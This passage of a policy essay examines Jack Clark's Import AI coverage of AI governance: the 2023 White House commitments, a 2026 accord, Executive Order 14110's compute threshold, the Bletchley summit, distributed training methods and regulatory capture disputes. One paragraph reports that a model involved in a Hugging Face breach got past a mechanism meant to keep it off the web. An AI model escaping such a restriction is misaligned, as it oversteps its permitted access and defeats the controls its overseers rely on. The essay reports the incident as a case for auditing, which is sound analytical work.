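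Companies did worst on protecting their weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was about 17%. Anthropic was the only company to mention a programme against insider threats. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got credit for sharing information with the government, because both had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. So a version of Clark's P0 came about in the United States, through separate agreements.

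These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well without saying so gets a zero. Some companies also got points for measures that didn't apply to them. Anthropic received full marks for labelling audio and pictures, although Claude produced only text. Without those four questions, its score would be about 77%. The bigger problem is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first signatories scored better because the promises already suited how they worked. They blamed the White House for creating no way to monitor the commitments, and recommended that companies publish a progress report six months after making such promises.

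### The 2026 accord

The next White House agreement addressed some of the same issues. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred name for AI in general. The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed it, as did Elon Musk and OpenAI's president. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), the accord recommends that companies have internal controls that track dangerous abilities and block cyberattacks, a dedicated team to run the controls, an external auditor to check that they work, and an independent board committee to read the auditor's reports.

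The auditor is the real improvement on 2023, when the companies promised outside testing but nobody had the job of checking their safeguards as a whole. The need for one had become fairly obvious. Deutscher notes that OpenAI had disclosed the month before that a model involved in a breach of the AI company Hugging Face had got past a mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews.

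But the accord is still voluntary, and the auditors answer to the companies' boards. A separate arrangement comes closer to what Clark wanted in 2023. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the leading companies agreed in August to a framework that lets the government review frontier models. The public could not read the framework. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, sent Trump a coalition letter on 9 September asking him to release the text, because the process gave the government priority access to frontier systems in secret. Clark had wanted the taskforce to persuade people by publishing its work, which isn't possible with a confidential review.

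### The charge of regulatory capture

Clark himself predicted in his taskforce essay that companies would by default "do mass regulatory capture" while building ever more powerful systems, in what he called "a quiet and dull transfer of power". He repeated the warning at the UN. He thought the main cause would be ignorance, since officials who can't test a model have to believe the people selling it. He hoped for a "public option" for superintelligence, by which he meant giving the public, universities and governments more say in how companies deploy AI, rather than having the state run it.

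In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded to an essay in which Clark had described his fear of the technology. Sacks wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Anthropic had recently endorsed one of these laws, California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

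Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that the company would prefer a single national standard and had supported the California law because Congress hadn't passed one. The law's main duties fell on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so start-ups were exempt. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it made no sense for the company to harm them.

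Amodei had the stronger argument, because neither the California law nor anything Clark proposed in 2023 put much of a burden on small developers. The tests in Clark's taskforce essay were aimed mostly at frontier companies, including Anthropic, and the White House commitments exempted weaker models. Fixed costs like audits do weigh more on small companies, and a start-up that grows will eventually cross the threshold. But Sacks needed evidence that the rules kept competitors out, and his post didn't offer any.

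Another charge of regulatory capture, that Anthropic and its rivals got rules too mild to trouble them, is harder to answer. Clark's plan would have put little burden on Anthropic, since the company already sold API access. He gave ideas for regulation a lower priority than testing, and he told the UN that rules without good measurements would fail, while also saying that good measurements didn't exist. Governments that took this literally would have waited years to regulate. But a government can require companies to report accidents or protect their model weights without knowing how to test a model for abilities such as deception.

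Clark's position also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether his advice was sincere or convenient. Before Hogarth could chair the taskforce, he had to agree to measures against conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. Clark was only offering suggestions, so nobody asked the same of him. He did at least recommend that governments hire their own engineers, which was the best protection against people in his position. The 2026 accord, made by the administration that Sacks advised, leaves the companies to appoint their own auditors.

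## How did Import AI cover the Executive Order and the Bletchley summit?

Import AI hardly covered either event. Clark posted thirteen issues (346 to 358) on his website between the end of October 2023 and early 2024. None has an item on Executive Order 14110 or on what governments agreed at Bletchley Park. He summarised a British report and a speech from just before the summit, and later mentioned the events in passing. He gave more attention to a new training method that he believed could undermine rules like those in the order.

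### What the order required

President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its text (Federal Register, 2023) covers topics from DNA synthesis to watermarks, but section 4.2 was the most relevant to frontier companies. In it, Biden directed the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a national defence law, to make companies report on any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

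A company above the threshold had to tell the government what training it was doing or planning, who held the model's weights, and how it protected the training and the weights from attackers. It also had to hand over the results of red-team tests. Until official guidance on testing existed, that meant any tests it had run on whether the model could copy itself, influence events, find and exploit software flaws, or help someone make biological weapons. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

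These duties were compulsory, unlike the White House commitments of July. Section 4.2 gave officials information but no power to stop a training run or a release, and companies had to report test results only if they had run tests. Biden also gave the Energy Department 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could help with nuclear, biological or chemical threats. This was similar to the misuse testing Clark had recommended to the British taskforce.

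Five months later, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024) estimated the cost of reaching the threshold. He assumed that a developer would use Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and get 40% of that in practice. Reaching 10^26 operations would then take 34.7 million chip-hours, or $69 million at $2 an hour. He added 50% for bugs and failed runs, for a total of $104 million. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower, for which the same calculation gave about $10 million.

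Clark thought very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run but many had spent $10 million, so he predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He also repeated his point from July that governments would need staff who could interpret test results. He overstated the American rule a little by saying that models above the threshold had to go through intensive testing, when section 4.2 was mainly about reporting.

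His arithmetic also shows why a fixed threshold becomes less useful over time. As chips get cheaper and faster, 10^26 operations cost less, and the rule applies to more companies, whether or not their models are near the frontier. The order allowed for this by requiring the Commerce Department to update the definition regularly.

The department didn't have long to do so, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). In a second order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), he had officials review everything that agencies had done under the revoked order. California's SB 53 uses the same number, 10^26 operations, to define a frontier model.

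### What governments agreed at Bletchley

About 150 people attended the summit on 1 and 2 November. On the first day, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, through deliberate misuse or loss of control. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop policies suited to their own circumstances. New Zealand joined a year later. Getting China and the United States to agree on a description of the danger was a diplomatic achievement, but the declaration didn't require any specific action.

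A smaller group produced the testing plan on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the group included ten countries, the EU and the main Western AI companies, including Anthropic, but not China. The governments recognised an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders tested frontier models before and after release. They planned to invest in their own testers and to share results where they safely could. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do this work, and the United States was setting up its own.

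The British hosts described the outcome more boldly. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Later, it says the companies agreed only to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. This wording left open who would decide what was appropriate and what would happen if a model did badly.

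The participants left the harder questions for later summits in South Korea and France. Several suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Others proposed treating a model as dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or testing models early in training, as Conjecture had wanted in July.

Dario Amodei spoke for Anthropic at the summit and presented its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September. Under the policy, Anthropic sorts models into safety levels by how dangerous their abilities are, and promises not to train or release more dangerous models until it has the safeguards their level requires. Import AI has no item on the policy in these issues, although it was relevant to the summit's main business and Clark, as head of Anthropic's policy work, was well placed to explain it.

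### The week before the summit

In issue 346, Clark summarised a British government assessment of generative AI, partly based on work by the intelligence services. Its main conclusion was that over the next 18 months AI was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones, though it would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. Criminals would use it for fraud, ransomware and voice cloning. Terrorists might use it for propaganda and planning, but would still need physical supplies to carry out a sophisticated attack. The government also thought open-source models would spread dangerous abilities around the world.

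Clark's explanation was that companies were trying to build "everything machines", which by their nature can do bad things as well as good. This is a fair account of why misuse is hard to remove from a general-purpose model, but it doesn't help much in estimating how much harm to expect and how soon, which the assessment tried to do.

The same item covers the speech that Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, gave on 26 October. Sunak warned that in extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. Clark praised him for replacing the usual optimism of such speeches with "constructive pessimism". He also listed Sunak's plans: the safety institute, an international panel to report on the state of AI science, and almost a billion pounds for a supercomputer. Clark thought the supercomputer was sensible and compared it to an American proposal for a national AI research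 resource.

Clark did not mention in the item that he had advised the taskforce that grew into the institute, or that his company made models the institute would test. He had disclosed his interests more carefully in July.

### Incumbents and newcomers

The order and the summit next appear in *Import AI 347*, the issue of 6 November, as background to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, a paper by well-known academics from several countries, led by Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Clark reported that the paper called on companies and governments to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. It also called on governments to audit models during training, monitor large clusters, give regulators the power to pause development, and perhaps license the developers of powerful systems.

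Clark called many of the recommendations sensible, but he thought most of them looked like the reaction of "existing political incumbents" to a newcomer that disrupts their power. The incumbents want to see the newcomer clearly and "nullify it if it poses a threat". He attributed this to a tiny number of companies knowing things about the future of AI that nobody else knew. He suspected AI policy would be simpler if there were many more developers. He blamed governments for there being so few, because they had chosen not to fund basic research and supercomputers, and he wanted people to spend more time acknowledging "this essential failure".

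The paper gave a different reason for its proposals. In the passages Clark quoted, it said that humanity was putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far fewer into making it safe, and was already late in correcting this. Licences and powers to pause would suit a government that felt threatened by a rival, so those proposals fit both explanations. But a government that merely wanted to control AI companies would have little reason to put a third of its own AI budget into research on honesty and interpretability, so the spending target fits only the paper's explanation.

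The two explanations also lead to opposite policies. More developers would help if the trouble is that a few companies hold too much power, but if the trouble is that a powerful model could escape control or help someone build a weapon, they would mean more models to audit and more chances for somebody to be careless. Clark's claim that more developers would make policy simpler is therefore doubtful for the risks the paper was about. He had recognised this conflict in his August essay on confusion but left it out here.

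Readers could also have judged his criticism more easily if he had disclosed his interest. His own company, Anthropic, was one of the newcomers, so he was describing proposals to regulate it as a reaction by people who were losing power.

The complaint about public research has more merit, though money was not the only problem. In *Import AI 358*, Clark described what was then the American government's largest public training run, on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The researchers trained a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 processors, but only for a few steps. By comparison, Facebook planned to own about 350,000 H100 chips by the end of 2024.

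Frontier had 75,264 processors by Clark's count, so the run used only about 4% of the machine. Much of the difficulty was in the software, because Frontier has AMD chips and the researchers had to rewrite tools built for Nvidia's. The United States had paid for the most powerful publicly known supercomputer, but hadn't built it with language models in mind or hired enough people to use it for them. Clark's advice to Britain, which was mostly about hiring engineers, addressed this problem better than his complaint in issue 347 did.

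### Training without one big cluster

Training a large model ordinarily requires thousands of chips close together, because they must constantly exchange results over very fast links. A government can therefore hope to find the biggest training runs by watching the biggest clusters. In issue 349, published that November, Clark reported on DiLoCo, a Google DeepMind method that reduces the need to keep the chips close together and connected by such fast links.

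With DiLoCo, several clusters train the same model separately and only occasionally send their changes to be combined. The clusters can be far apart and use different types of chip. DeepMind's researchers found that this needed 500 times less communication than fully synchronised training and produced a model that was slightly better at predicting text. Clark wrote that the easier distributed training becomes, the harder it gets to govern AI with "blunt tools targeted at big blobs of compute".

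Clark was rightly cautious about the result. The researchers had trained models of 60, 150 and 400 million parameters, while commercial models had tens or hundreds of billions. They expected the method to work even better at larger sizes but hadn't shown it. Clark asked whether distributed models would lose quality at the largest scales, and how much each additional cluster would reduce efficiency.

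Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so the largest DiLoCo model, with 400 million parameters, needed about 2.4 billion operations per token. Meta had trained Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, far more than DeepMind's dataset contained. Training the DiLoCo model on that many would have taken about 4.8 × 10^21 operations, roughly one twenty-thousandth of the 10^26 that triggered a report.

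In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect went further when it finished training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using computers on several continents. By the same formula, that took 6 × 10^22 operations, still only about 1/1,700 of the threshold. Big companies were much closer to the threshold because they own fast private links between their data centres. Google had trained Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, across several data centres.

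Clark returned to the subject in *Import AI 367*, where he covered another Google method, DiPaCo, under a headline about "breaking AI policy". In issue 410, he reported $50 million for distributed training.

The order's duty to report a model depended only on the total number of operations, so a company that split its training between ten cities would still have had to report it. The duty to report a cluster was easier to avoid because it applied only to machines in "a single datacenter" that could together perform 10^20 operations a second, or about 50,000 H100s on Clark's figures. A company with 40,000 H100s in each of two data centres would not have had to report either cluster. Together they could have reached 10^26 operations in about 18 days, if splitting the work didn't slow it down.

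The order had another gap. Biden wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models, but the provisional definition covered only training on one of these single-site clusters. A foreign developer could have avoided being reported by renting computing power at two sites.

So the weakness Clark found was real, but it mostly affected the government's ability to catch people who didn't report their training runs. An honest company would have reported its run wherever the chips were. Hiding a run would still have required tens of thousands of expensive chips, which a government can trace through sales and electricity use even when no single building stands out.

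In other items, Clark extended the argument to running existing models. Issue 352 described software that ran small language models on four phones. In December, *Import AI 354* (Clark, 2023) covered PETALS, which let people share ordinary computers over the internet to run the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM. Clark wrote that most AI policy assumed centralised computing, and that PETALS could prove this assumption wrong for running and adapting models.

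This is a stronger objection than DiLoCo was at the time, because PETALS already worked with a large model. But it only applies once people have the weights. Nobody could run GPT-4 or Claude this way unless the weights leaked, so governments should protect weights before release. The order at least required companies to report how they were protecting them.

### What Britain built

Clark had most wanted the British taskforce to be able to put any question to any frontier model. At Bletchley, the companies present said they would let the new AI Safety Institute test their models before release, which is roughly what he had asked for. The institute's first task was to have its tests ready for models coming out in 2024, which matches his second priority.

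At the summit, the British government commissioned a large international review of the field, the State of the Science report, with Bengio as chair, although Clark had ranked such reviews as a lower priority. The institute also grew far beyond the 15 to 20 people Clark had proposed.

Clark shouldn't be credited with the design, because companies had promised the taskforce early access before he published his essay, and plenty of other people were calling for tests. The essay is more useful as evidence of what well-informed people in the industry found acceptable. Neither Clark nor the government settled what should happen after a bad result. The institute could test a model only if the company agreed, and it could not block a release.

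The institute's later work fits Clark's list quite well. In 2024 it released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, which addressed his complaint that such software was poor. That autumn it tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, with its American counterpart. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, to focus on crime and national security rather than bias and free speech. Clark had also ranked tests for bias below tests for misuse. By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, still relying on the companies' cooperation.

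### "Overdetermined"

About a month after the summit, Clark opened issue 351 with an essay about how much anyone can change the course of AI. He wrote that people near the centre of the field feel they have a lot of influence, and that this is nearly always "a hubristic illusion". If investment in AI continues for long enough, he argued, almost everything the technology makes possible will happen. He concluded that "the technology is overdetermined", meaning that so many people have reasons to develop it that no one person's decision makes the difference.

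He applied the same thinking to regulation in another item, one of the few that mentioned Biden's order. He argued that if governments require a licence to develop something, people will find ways to develop it untraceably. His example was Shoggoth Systems, an anonymous project for distributing models and other software without a central host. The project shows that some people want to evade controls, but it is little evidence of whether they could train a frontier model in secret, which would take far more than a place to publish the code.

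The essay is persuasive about individuals. If Clark had left Anthropic in 2023, other people would have kept building language models. The essay is weaker as a guide for governments, because they can act together and change how much money a technology gets. Nuclear power was possible everywhere, but countries built very different amounts of it. Even if every possible AI system will exist eventually, it still matters whether good tests and safeguards exist first.

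Clark writes that individuals can make an AI ability arrive sooner by spending money on it, describe what is coming, do both, or refuse to take part. He doesn't list delaying an ability, although if spending more makes it arrive sooner, spending less should delay it. His list is a fairly good description of Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models and warning people about them.

A week later, in issue 352, he was more hopeful about collective action. He discussed a paper on how countries would respond to an asteroid that might hit the Earth in 2036, in which a major danger was that politicians would put off decisions. He suggested an international working group on artificial general intelligence, connected to national institutions responsible for preparing for it. Governments had started to build something like that at Bletchley in November, but Clark didn't mention this.
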